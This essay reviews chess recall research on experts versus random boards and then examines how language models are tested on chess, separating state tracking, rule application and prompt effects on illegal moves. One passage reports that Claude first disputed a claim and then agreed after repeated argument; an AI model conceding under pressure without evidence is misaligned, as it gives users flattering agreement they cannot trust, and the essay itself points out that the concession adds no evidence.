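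Vicente and Wang noticed that the usual random boards are not fully random. Because the pieces come from a master game, the board still has one king on each side and a typical number of queens, bishops and pawns. Masters may know better than weaker players which pieces to expect. Vicente and Wang therefore proposed a test in which chance would also decide which pieces appear. Their hypothesis predicted that masters would lose their advantage, while template theory predicted that they would keep a small one because familiar groups would still turn up by chance.

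Gobet and Waters ran the test in *The role of constraints in expert memory*, showing 36 players five positions of each of five kinds for five seconds each. The five kinds were game positions, the two kinds of random board, and boards on which they had randomised both the type and the location of either a third or two thirds of the pieces. The table gives the percentage of pieces recalled for three of the five kinds.

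| Players | Game position | Original pieces, random squares | Random pieces, random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7 | 18.3 | 14.8 |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
| Class A and B (10) | 55.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Class C and D (7) | 40.1 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Stronger players still remembered more when both the pieces and the squares were random. After allowing for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters found that the rating gap between an average club player and a grandmaster corresponded to remembering about 1.25 more pieces. Stronger players did not report trying harder, were no better with the mouse and did not put more pieces on wrong squares, so motivation, practice with computers and guessing are unlikely explanations.

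The result is weak evidence against the constraint attunement hypothesis. Skill accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in recall on these boards, and the grandmasters did slightly worse than the group below them. As the hypothesis predicted, the advantage of skill shrank as the boards became more random, although the differences among the three most random kinds were too small to be reliable.

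Template theory was also wrong about positions in which a third of the pieces were random. Its program, CHREST, predicted that grandmasters would recall 53 per cent of the board, but they recalled 28 per cent. Some players said they had concentrated on a small area whenever the board looked unnatural. When Gobet and Waters restricted CHREST to two rows, its scores came closer to people's, but they hadn't recorded which players used this strategy, so the explanation remains a guess.

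In *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, Vicente (2000) defended the hypothesis as the only one with an explicit theory of the environment. He argued that theories of mental mechanisms had not met their burden of proof, and that psychologists should combine the two approaches. He also suggested that even a fully random board has some structure, because the board and pieces look the same as always. Gobet and Waters answered that weaker players are just as familiar with their appearance. Simon and Gobet objected more broadly that the hypothesis is very hard to refute if supporters can name a new regularity after each result.

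### What each kind of randomness removes

De Groot's colleagues in Amsterdam had already tried four degrees of randomness in the 1960s, and Vicente and Wang's proposal added a fifth. Boards also differ in which regularities they lose:

| Board | What remains | What changes or disappears | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours exchanged | Relations between pieces, side of the board | Which player has which formation | About the same as for game positions |
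| Left and right exchanged | Relations between pieces | Usual locations | About 10 points lower |
| Quarters of four games combined | Usual locations, groups within each quarter | Overall plan | Close to game positions |
| Quarters moved to new corners | Groups within each quarter | Usual locations, overall plan | Close to random boards |
| Original pieces on random squares | Set of pieces | Usual locations and most familiar groups | Very low, with a small advantage for experts |
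| Random pieces on random squares | Number of pieces | The set of pieces as well | Very low, with a small advantage for experts |

Standard random boards remove several regularities at once, so a drop in recall can't be traced to any one of them. The mirrored and hybrid boards are more informative because each changes less. An experimenter has to choose a kind of randomness that removes the regularity being tested and leaves the rest of the task intact. Gobet and Waters calculated that only about one in 34 of their fully random boards would have exactly one king on each side. That doesn't matter in a recall test, but most of these boards would be useless for testing whether someone can find a legal move.

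## Carrying the experiment over to language models

The recall experiment works because people have a small short-term memory and only five seconds to look. Neither limit applies to a language model. If a tester gives it a position as a FEN line and asks it to repeat the position, the line is still in the model's input when it answers, so it can copy the tokens. Copying takes no knowledge of chess, and a random board should be barely harder to copy than a game position. The tester also can't shorten the viewing time, because the model processes its whole input before it answers.

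No published study appears to have run the brief-exposure recall experiment on a language model. Researchers have kept the comparison between familiar and random material but changed the task. The study closest to the human design is *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026), which asked language models for the best move in well-known opening positions and in two kinds of random position.

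A recall test would make more sense for recurrent networks than for transformers. Walker and Lyons explain that a transformer can go back to any earlier move each time it makes a prediction, while a recurrent network compresses the moves so far into an internal state that it updates with every move. The test would at least measure how much of the move history that state retains.

### What can go wrong with a borrowed test

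Researchers have given models many other tests from psychology, and a memory test called n-back shows how easily researchers can misread the results. The person or model is shown letters one at a time and has to say whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. GPT-3.5 did well when n was 1 and much worse when n was 2 or 3, and the researchers who ran the test concluded that its working memory held about three items, much like a person's.

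*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) examined which earlier letter each model compared with the current one. Given 2-back instructions, the weakest models did the 1-back task almost perfectly, comparing each letter with the one just before it. The middle group, which included GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task and drift towards an easier one. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged about 85 per cent of letters correctly even in a 10-back task, after worked examples of the easier versions. If a person made the weakest models' errors, we would probably think they had misunderstood the instructions, and we would not take their score as a measure of memory.

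Wrong answers can be just as informative in chess. Suppose a model receives 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Be2, an unusual third move, and has to give the resulting position. If it leaves the bishop on f1, it may have stopped one move early. If it puts the bishop on b5, where it goes in the Ruy Lopez, it has probably substituted a familiar position for the real one.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to human tests for models more generally. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before anyone compares scores across two groups, they argue, the test must have measurement invariance, which means that

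F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ (xi) is the trait the test should measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. People or models with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A recall test fails this condition because a model can get a perfect score by copying and a person can't.

The objection is weaker against a test of state tracking. The tester does not have to assume that the model has a human trait, because the true position can be checked and the comparison is between one model's results on two kinds of material. The objection would matter again if someone compared a model's score with a chess master's. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, advises researchers to test people and models under the same conditions and to justify any difference. She also recommends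 control conditions that separate the ability being tested from other ways of getting the answer, which is the purpose of random positions.

Small changes in wording can distort even a comparison within one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have humanlike moral preferences, although their answers depended as much on punctuation as on ethical principles. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) added the number of moves to checkmate to a chess prompt. The share of legal moves rose from 5.5 to 20.0 per cent for one small model and fell from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent for another of the same size. For such reasons, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) emphasised robust ways of collecting responses when they repeated five classic experiments with language models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. A comparison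 of game positions with random ones should therefore use the same prompt for both and be repeated with other prompts.

### Copying, applying the rules and tracking the state

Chess tests for language models set three different tasks, and reports often treat them as one. The opening moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 can serve for all of them:

| Task | The model receives | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The FEN line after these moves | The same FEN line |
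| Applying the rules | The FEN line after these moves | A legal move, such as Bb5 |
| State tracking | The list of moves | The FEN line |

Only state tracking requires the model to apply the transition rule repeatedly, once for each move from the starting position on. A model that receives the FEN line already has the state. It still has to work out which piece stands where, and it has to consider the board after a move to see whether that move would leave its own king under attack, but this requires applying the rule at most once.

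*SEAM* (2025) includes a clear test of rule application, in which the model gets a position and has to tell legal moves from illegal ones, some of which look plausible but leave the king in check. The three sets of positions used by Pleiss and colleagues also test rule application, because the models received every position as a FEN line. *MET-Bench* (2025) tests state tracking by presenting the moves of real games as text or pictures and asking for the final location of every piece. Walker and Lyons ask for the full state after every move of the game, so their results also show when the first error occurs.

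Giving a model a list of moves and asking for a legal next move tests both state tracking and rule application. If the answer is illegal, the model may have tracked the position incorrectly or misapplied the rules to the correct position.

### Randomly placed and randomly played positions

A tester can make a random position by putting pieces on random squares or by playing random legal moves from the starting position. Pleiss and colleagues did both. For the first method, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side. They rejected boards with impossible pawns, boards where the game was already over, and boards where the side that had just moved was in check. For the second, they played ten random moves for each side and discarded any position that appeared in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. The familiar positions were openings that occurred at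 least 1,000 times in the same database.

Each set had 500 positions:

| | Familiar openings | Randomly played | Randomly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of legal moves | 26.3 | 31.2 | 19.8 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 4.4 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| White's material, in pawns | 39.0 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
| Side to move in check | 0.4% | 3.4% | 54.0% |

Material is the total conventional value of the pieces, with 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, and a full set without the king is worth 39. Randomly played positions resemble the openings on most of these measures. Randomly placed positions follow the rules and the FEN format but have far fewer pieces and far more checks. They also have no move history to track, so they can test only copying and rule application.

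Randomly played games are suitable for testing state tracking because they start from the normal position, follow the same rules and come with a move list. They also don't have to include moves that are new to the model. Walker and Lyons found the same 1,968 moves in their 10 million human games and their 10,000 random ones, defining each move by its starting square, landing square and any promotion. Their models had therefore already been exposed to every move in the random games, though in other positions.

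Random games last much longer than human ones because random players seldom checkmate each other. Walker and Lyons's random games averaged about 328 single moves, compared with 69 for the human games. To make the comparison fairer, they cut each random game to the length of a human one. Game length changed the ranking of the models, with one network coming second of four on the shortened games and last on the full-length ones.

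### The argument from random material

The reasoning behind these tests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules are the same in every position.
2. A system that tracks the state and applies the rules should therefore err equally often on familiar and random material of equal difficulty.
3. Random material removes familiarity and nothing else.
4. So any extra errors on random material measure reliance on familiar patterns.

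The rules are the same in every position, but positions differ in which rules matter. A model might learn how every piece moves but never check whether its own king is under attack. This would cause few illegal moves in most openings, where almost any move that a piece can make is legal. But if the king is in check and only three of thirty such moves deal with it, a model that picks one of the thirty at random will make an illegal move nine times out of ten. The model would therefore make many more illegal moves on boards with randomly placed pieces, where checks are common, even though it treats familiar and random positions in exactly the same way.

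Pleiss and colleagues argue that deciding whether a move is legal is a bounded procedure and gets no harder in an unfamiliar position. This holds for a program that checks every rule each time, but not for a system that applies some rules less reliably than others. Training on ordinary games could easily produce such a system, because those games give it little practice with the rarer rules.

Expecting equal error rates is also too strict. Chess masters know the rules, but when Saariluoma dictated games to them, they lost track of more pieces in random legal games than in real ones. A listener who isn't sure whether a bishop went to e7 or d6 can often work it out from familiarity with similar games, but not when the moves are random. Extra errors on random games may therefore mean that a system has lost this aid, while it still tracks most of the board by applying the rules.

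There is little evidence that people stay equally accurate when they only have to apply the rules. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks. Replacing the usual piece symbols with unfamiliar letters slowed the players down, but their error rate stayed below 1 per cent. That experiment changed how the pieces looked, so it doesn't show what happens when their arrangement is strange. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested people on the positions used in their own study.

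A model that can apply the rules may also fail to do so for reasons that have little to do with chess. In the same tests, 40 per cent of Claude Opus's answers on randomly placed positions reached a length limit because the model began to reason in writing instead of giving the short, fixed-format answer the instructions called for. Nearly all of these answers counted as illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues also report the results without them. The decline on unfamiliar positions remains, but some of the original gap came from the answer format.

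The weakest premise is that randomizing the positions removes only their familiarity. Random positions also differ from openings in material, number of moves, frequency of checks and the text of their FEN lines. A model's tokenizer may split a common FEN line into a few familiar tokens and a strange one into many small fragments, so the model may have more trouble reading the board before it applies any rules.

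Mirroring a chess position left to right comes closer to varying familiarity alone than Pleiss and colleagues allow. They think no one can do this in chess, because a position outside the range of human games has to have an unusual structure. But if neither side can castle, mirroring leaves the checks and the number of legal moves unchanged. Castling matters because the king in the mirrored position stands on the d-file, and the rules don't allow it to castle from there, as Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had to remove castling rights from 349 of their 500 mirrored pairs, which left the two positions in each of those pairs slightly different. The FEN text still changes, but most other differences are gone.

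The conclusion also treats reliance on patterns as all or nothing. "A knight on g1 can go to f3 if no piece of its own colour is there" is a local pattern, and a model could learn it from examples without learning how knights move in general. A model that had learned such a pattern for every piece, square and obstacle would have learned the rules of movement. The performance gap between familiar and random positions shows how widely a model's patterns apply, and a moderate gap could come from a model that tracks most squares correctly and guesses the rest.

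### Matching the positions

An invented example shows how much a raw gap can mislead. Suppose a model proposes an illegal move in 2 per cent of game positions, and the side to move is not in check in any of them. Half of the random positions are in check. The model errs on 70 per cent of those and on 10 per cent of the others, so its error rate on random positions is

(0.5 × 70) + (0.5 × 10) = 40 per cent

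The raw gap is 40 − 2 = 38 percentage points. If the tester compares only positions without check, the gap is 10 − 2 = 8 points, so checks account for the other 30.

The game positions include no checks, so those 30 points don't show that familiarity is irrelevant when the king is in check. The tester also needs game positions with the king in check. If the model errs on about 70 per cent of those too, it has trouble with checks in general. If it errs on only 5 per cent, unfamiliarity makes checks much harder, and the matched gap of 8 points understates the effect.

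Pleiss and colleagues' own figures follow the same pattern. More than half of each model's illegal moves on randomly placed boards came when the side to move was in check. Excluding those positions reduced the difference between randomly played and randomly placed boards, but did not eliminate it for any model. The remaining difference may include the effects of material and of the number of legal moves, which a tester would have to match in the same way.

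### What each kind of system should do

A single gap can't show whether a model relies on patterns or on rules, but several changes to the material together can give a better idea. The table gives the expected results for two extreme cases, a system that depends entirely on familiar patterns and one that applies the rules in the same way everywhere:

| Change | Pattern-based system | Rule-based system |
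|---|---|---|
| Familiar groups survive in a new overall position | Few extra errors, unless a distant piece matters | No extra errors |
| Left and right exchanged, no castling rights | More errors | No extra errors |
| Longer games | Errors rise faster in random games | Errors rise equally in both |
| More training on ordinary games | The gap closes slowly, if at all | Errors fall together |

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, measured something close to the first column. They built a system that finds the most similar position among three million training puzzles and copies its move. They compared it with an image generator they had trained to mark the best move on a picture of the board. On new puzzles, the copying system found the best move 18.6 per cent of the time and the image generator 56.0 per cent.

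The image generator and the copying system differed most when the researchers changed a single piece so that another move became best. Nearly all the local patterns survive such a change, but they now point to the wrong answer. The image generator found the new best move in 39.5 per cent of cases, and the copying system found it in 6.7 per cent. The image generator still kept the old move in 35.3 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the copying system did. On puzzles far from anything in the training set, the copying system's score fell to 8.7 per cent, less than half its usual score, while the image generator's fell only to 50.4 per cent.

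Exchanging left and right lowered the copying system's score by 4.3 percentage points, almost a quarter of its total, and the image generator's by 1.9. Exchanging the colours lowered neither score and had no reliable effect on human players, so it is of little use for telling the two kinds of system apart. The experiment shows that the predictions can separate copying from something more general, but it does not show what language models do, because these systems work with pictures and look for the best move.

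Hu and colleagues tested six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They removed all the pawns from positions and asked the models how large White's advantage was before and after the board was rotated 180 degrees. The rotation should not affect the answer, because pawns are the only pieces whose direction of movement depends on their colour. Each model's two answers were within three pawns' worth of each other in at most 10.6 per cent of the 500 pairs, and the models often declared the rotated positions illegal. A system that relied on patterns tied to particular squares would behave this way. However, a system can also know all the rules and still judge White's advantage inconsistently.

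Longer games need more care, because errors accumulate in a rule-based system too. If it makes a mistake on a fraction ε (epsilon) of moves and never recovers, the chance that its state is still correct after t moves is

(1 − ε)^t

With ε = 0.005, or one mistake in 200 moves, this is 82 per cent after 40 moves and 67 per cent after 80. A decline with length is therefore not evidence that a system relies on patterns. But for a rule-based system, ε is the same in real and random games, so the two curves should coincide. For a pattern-based system, ε grows as a random game moves away from familiar positions, so the curves start together and then separate, as they did for Saariluoma's masters between moves 15 and 25.

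The prediction about training is the hardest to test, because the companies that make the largest models seldom disclose their training data. Tang avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on chess positions paired with their best moves. A model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions proposed legal moves in 98.5 per cent of new checkmate puzzles. One trained on positions from games between chess programs did so in 28.3 per cent, although the rules are the same in games and puzzles.

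Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a model finds legal moves. But the model trained on games had only 54,681 positions, about one for every 244 puzzles used to train the other model, and much less training overall. It may have failed on puzzles because they were unfamiliar or because it had seen too little chess to learn the rules. To separate these explanations, Tang would have to train both models on equal numbers of positions and test each on both games and puzzles.

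## What an illegal move does and does not show

Most people who test language models on chess count illegal moves. An illegal move sometimes means that the model has lost track of the board, but a model can also track every piece correctly and still give an answer that a checking program rejects.

### Five causes

Some answers are rejected only because of their notation. After 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6, either of White's knights can go to d2, so a player has to write Nbd2 or Nfd2. A model that writes Nd2 may have the whole position right, but a strict checker will reject its answer. Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, a program that runs matches between language models, instead picks one of the two knight moves at random. The same answer can therefore count as illegal in one test and legal in another, and it is not evidence against state tracking in either.

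A model that has only the move list can fail to update its record of the position. In the Ruy Lopez, after 3.Bb5 a6, White usually retreats the bishop to a4. Suppose White takes a knight instead and a black pawn recaptures (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6). If the model now proposes 5.Ba4, it is trying to move a bishop that has been captured. This error counts directly against state tracking because the model's state is out of date.

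If the model receives the position as a FEN line, it has nothing to track, but it can still make an illegal move by misreading the line. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, White's first rank is `RNBQKB1R`, where the digit stands for the empty square g1. A model that skips the digit puts the rook on g1 and may try to move it to h1, where the rook already is.

A model can also represent the position correctly and still break a rule. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bb5+, the bishop gives check and Black has only six legal replies. The natural developing move 3...Nf6 is illegal because it leaves the king in check. Failing to apply that rule is a weakness, but a different one from failing to track the state.

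A tester often can't tell from an illegal move alone whether the model misapplied a rule or lost track of a piece. If a model begins a game with the rook move Ra3, it may have failed to apply the rule that rooks can't jump, or it may have no record of the pawn on a2. To find out, the tester has to supply the board or ask the model where the pieces are.

The remaining cause of illegal moves is the prompt. After 1.e4 f5 2.Nh3 fxe4 3.Nf4 Nf6, a tester can paste in the whole game and ask for the next move, or chat with the model and mention only the latest move. The position is the same either way, but the same model may give a legal move with the first prompt and an illegal one with the second. The illegal move is then evidence that the model tracks the board poorly under that prompt, but only weak evidence about what it can do under a better one.

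### How much the prompt can change

The 2023 essay *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* shows how large this effect can be. In ordinary conversation, ChatGPT-3.5 could not find a legal move by move 8 of one game and by move 14 of another. The author then told it to play as a grandmaster, gave it the full record of the game before each move, and asked only for the next move. With this prompt, it played at roughly 1000 Elo and played legally for about 20 to 30 moves. In one game, the author opened as oddly as possible so that memorised openings wouldn't help, and ChatGPT still won by checkmate on move 19.

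The essay's claim that ChatGPT had "fully internalized the rules", based on that game, is too strong, because its own later examples include illegal moves. On move 20 of another game, ChatGPT tried to capture on g2 with a rook that was blocked by its own pawn. On move 33 of a third, when it had two queens, it tried to capture one with the other. Running the model again on the same position didn't help in either case.

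*LLMs aren't world models* (2025) describes the same tactic with the opposite result. The author played weak, unfamiliar moves against a language model, which by about move 10 tried to move a knight that wasn't there. A second attempt in August 2025 went wrong by move 9. The author concludes that language models have not learned that legal moves depend on where the pieces are. The 2023 game is a counterexample to that general claim. The essay doesn't give the prompt or name the model, so a difference in either may explain why the results differ.

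OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct stood out in 2023. Unlike the chat models, it is a completion model, which continues a given text. A later note on the 2023 essay puts it at 1800 to 2000 Elo, with consistently legal moves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that it could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game without making a few illegal moves.

Few people have carefully counted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's illegal moves. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight compared several models at chess, and played a random move for a model after ten failed attempts at a legal one. A forum commenter, snowwrestler, objected that no one who understands chess would need such a rule. Another commenter replied that the rule was for the weaker models, and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made no more than about 5 illegal moves in 8,205. At that rate, about 98 of every 100 forty-move games would contain no illegal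 moves.

Dynomight then looked for ways to improve the chat models. Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that two changes brought GPT-4o almost up to the level of the older model. Dynomight gave it three examples of a correct answer and had it repeat all the moves so far before giving its own move.

Repeating the moves adds no information about the game. It may help because the text just before the answer looks like the game records in the training data. Willison cites an OpenAI paper confirming that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. The repeated moves also give the model more tokens to compute with, so it doesn't have to work out the position in a single pass. Whichever explanation is right, GPT-4o could follow a game much better than its first results suggested.

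A prompt that should make tracking the board easier can also do harm. One reader of the 2023 essay had ChatGPT-3.5 keep a FEN line during the game. The model got the line wrong from the start and made its first illegal move on move 7. It had probably seen far fewer FEN lines than move lists in training.

### Whole games in 2025 and 2026

In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 models played Black against an opponent that played random moves. Each turn was a new conversation with no record of the game. The model could retrieve the current board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid reply, or used ten turns without moving.

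Such errors ended 71.9 per cent of games for ordinary models and 24.4 per cent for reasoning models, which are trained to reason in writing before they answer. The random opponent almost never won by checkmate. Reasoning models won 45.4 per cent of their games and ordinary models won 0.7 per cent. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games.

These errors are not failures to track state or apply the rules, because the model could fetch the current position and a list of legal moves on every turn. A program that picked moves at random from that list would never lose through an error, and would score about 50 per cent against an opponent that also moves at random. None of the ordinary models scored higher than that.

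Part of the trouble came from the test procedure. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, the score of o4-mini at its low setting rose from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7 to 36.7 per cent, while o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 86.7. Each setting had only 30 games, so this last rise amounts to four extra wins and could easily be chance.

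Some models give illegal moves even when the prompt lists the legal ones, as in Saplin's *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* The leaderboard reports the number of such replies per 1,000 moves.

What an illegal move can mean depends on what the model receives:

| The model receives | What it has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The moves so far | Track the state, apply the rules, write a move | ChatGPT games, 2023 |
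| The current position | Read the board, apply the rules, write a move | Game Arena |
| The position and all legal moves | Choose a move and copy it | LLM Chess |

Only the games in the first row test tracking. *A Harness for LLM Chess* argues that language models play badly mostly because people prompt them badly, and its author built a system that gives them memory and structure. The system also enforces legal moves, so a game without illegal moves can't show whether the models only needed better prompts.

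A language model can also contain another network that reads the board for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2026. Queen plays at 2697 Elo, but this network comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Without it, the language model has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

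Game Arena, which Google's data science platform Kaggle opened in August 2025, is stricter than LLM Chess. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the models get no list of legal moves and no outside tools. A model that makes an illegal move gets three more tries and forfeits the game if they all fail. The models receive the current position, normally as a FEN line, so even here an illegal move comes from misreading the board, misapplying a rule or writing the move in bad notation.

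At the opening tournament, Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games within eight moves. Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, compared the model's comments with the board. In some positions the model had the pieces on the right squares but was wrong about how they move, and in others it had pieces on the wrong squares. Only one of the four matches that day had more checkmates than forfeits, though The Spectator reports that most games in the whole tournament ended in checkmate.

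Retries can hide a high rate of illegal moves. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being illegal, and the attempts are independent. The probability of a forfeit within 40 moves is then

1 − (1 − p⁴)⁴⁰

If p is 10 per cent, the model will almost certainly make at least one illegal attempt in those 40 moves, but its chance of forfeiting is only 0.4 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has misread the board will probably misread it again, as ChatGPT seemed to do in 2023. Four failures in a row therefore suggest a lasting mistake about the position or the rules.

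The Game Arena rankings don't separate forfeits from ordinary defeats. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) gives estimated ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, based on more than 40 games between each pair of models. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the list (Kelly, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026). The newer models play better chess, but we can't tell from their ratings how often they make illegal moves.

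### From 8 to 73 per cent

More recent figures on illegal moves come from the ChessBench benchmark. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that the language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in July 2026, gives each model a coherence score. The score is the share of the model's moves that are legal, multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal moves.

A low score can still mean that illegal moves are rare. If a model makes 40 moves per game and has the same small chance of error on each, its score is the chance of a legal move raised to the power of 41. The last column uses this assumption to convert the scores:

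| Model | Coherence | Elo | Illegal moves, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 1029 | 1 in 460 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 1119 | 1 in 350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 1149 | 1 in 195 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | – | 1 in 150 |
| o3 | 0.716 | – | 1 in 120 |

A dash means the model was not in the top five by Elo. No comparable figures seem to have appeared for the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4.

Something other than illegal moves must explain a good part of the difference in strength between the models. GPT-5.4 has the best coherence but only the fourth-best Elo, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best Elo and ranks third in coherence. These rankings count against the summary's argument that weak play results from losing track of the board.

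Its main evidence is that a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent. This result can't settle whether models keep an adequate internal model of the board, although the summary calls it the decisive test, because the list can make up for errors in tracking the board, in applying the rules or in both. In the position above, White's bishop on b5 gives check. A model that has lost track of the bishop will probably miss the check, and so will a model that tracks the bishop correctly but doesn't test for check. With a list of Black's six legal replies, either model could choose a legal move.

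The summary acknowledges this at one point but still attributes the problem to state tracking, not knowledge of the rules. jonathan (2026), who published the summary, reports in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Claude disputed the underlying claim at first but agreed after repeated argument. Claude's eventual agreement adds no evidence for the claim.

Even with a list of every legal move to copy from, Opus still gave illegal answers 27 per cent of the time. Those failures probably came from the format of the answer or from not following the instructions. If they are equally common without the list, they account for 27 of the original 92 percentage points, and the other 65 are an unknown mixture of tracking and rule errors.

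The starting figure of 8 per cent is suspicious because, on the estimate above, another Claude model makes an illegal move about once in 150. The summary omits which version of Opus produced the figure, how many moves it covers and how Opus received the position. In the experiments by Pleiss and colleagues, many of Opus's answers counted as illegal because they hit a length limit, and something similar may have happened here.

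Careful benchmarks have such faults too. After an outside audit in October 2026, Epoch AI changed its Chess Puzzles benchmark so that a model that stops early gets a reminder to submit a move and can see how many tokens it has left.

A better experiment would give the model the same positions in three forms, as a move list, as a FEN line, and as a FEN line with all the legal moves. If a model's moves were legal 70, 90 and 98 per cent of the time respectively, the 20-point gap between the first two forms would come mostly from errors in tracking the position, and the 8-point gap between the last two mostly from errors in applying the rules. The remaining 2 per cent would be errors in copying or format. This breakdown would still be rough, because a model may read move lists more easily than FEN lines, as ChatGPT-3.5 seemed to.

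### Why a run of legal moves is not proof

A model can make a legal move even when its representation of the board is wrong. Suppose that after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 it still represents White's knight as being on g1. White has 29 legal moves on that mistaken board, and 21 of them are also legal on the real one. If the model picks one of the 29 at random, its move will be legal about 72 per cent of the time and won't reveal the mistake. Popular moves such as Bb5, Bc4 and d4 are legal on both boards, so they won't reveal it either.

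Ten random choices in a row would fail to reveal such an error only about 4 per cent of the time, assuming the odds stay similar from move to move. A long run of legal moves is therefore good evidence that a model is tracking most of the active pieces correctly. It is much weaker evidence about a rook that stays in its corner all game, or about castling rights that the model never tries to use. Researchers can search for move sequences that expose errors of this kind, which an ordinary game may never reveal.

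One game without illegal moves is also weak evidence that a model rarely makes them. A model that moves illegally 7 per cent of the time will still get through 40 moves without a mistake in about one game in twenty. Short games are even less informative. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* reports one game against each of several models. DeepSeek R1 was one of only three that finished without inventing a piece or a move, but it was checkmated early and so had fewer chances to make such a mistake.

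A model's opening moves may come from memory. Pinhata noticed that Kimi K2 played well while it could follow known openings, then quickly got much worse. Almost every game in that tournament began with the Sicilian Defence, one of the openings people write about most, so the first several legal moves were weak evidence that any of the models was tracking the board.

Unusual openings are a better test, though they don't always rule out a shortcut. In a game that a reader of the 2023 essay played against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, White began 1.e4 e5 2.Ke2 Ke7 and walked the king to h3. The model copied each step until its king reached h6, then answered 7.Nf3 with 7...Nf6. All seven of its moves were legal, in a position that hardly anyone has ever played. But a program with no information about chess could have produced the same moves by mirroring White's last move each time.

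White's next move, 8.d4, opened a diagonal for the bishop on c1 and put the black king in check. Copying that move with 8...d5 would have been illegal. The model moved its king to g6, out of check. That reply is better evidence that the model was tracking the position than its previous seven moves.

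## Legal moves in unfamiliar positions

Pleiss and colleagues tested five language models on their three sets of 500 positions: familiar openings, randomly played positions and randomly placed positions. The models received each position as a FEN line, so the results measure how well they read the board and apply the rules, not how well they track state.

The prompt asked for the best move in both UCI and standard notation, followed by a justification of up to three sentences. It warned that an illegal move would count as a failure. The justification came after the move, so writing it couldn't help a model choose the move.

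### Illegal moves on three kinds of board

The table gives the percentage of illegal moves. Except for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the models ran with as little written reasoning as their settings allowed.

| Model | Released | Familiar openings | Randomly played | Randomly placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | August 2025 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
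| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | August 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The GPT figures are for moves in UCI notation, and those for Gemini and Claude are for standard notation.

Gemini 3 Flash made one illegal move in 500 familiar openings, 41 in the randomly played positions and 258 on the boards with randomly placed pieces. The other models got worse in the same order, although GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves only on the boards with randomly placed pieces.

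In one position with randomly placed pieces, White is in check and has a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen. The best move is Kb6, which takes the king out of check. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured something with a knight, but both moves were illegal because they left the king under attack. GPT-4o tried to move the pawn sideways from b7 to g7. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning got out of check legally, but its move lost the game.

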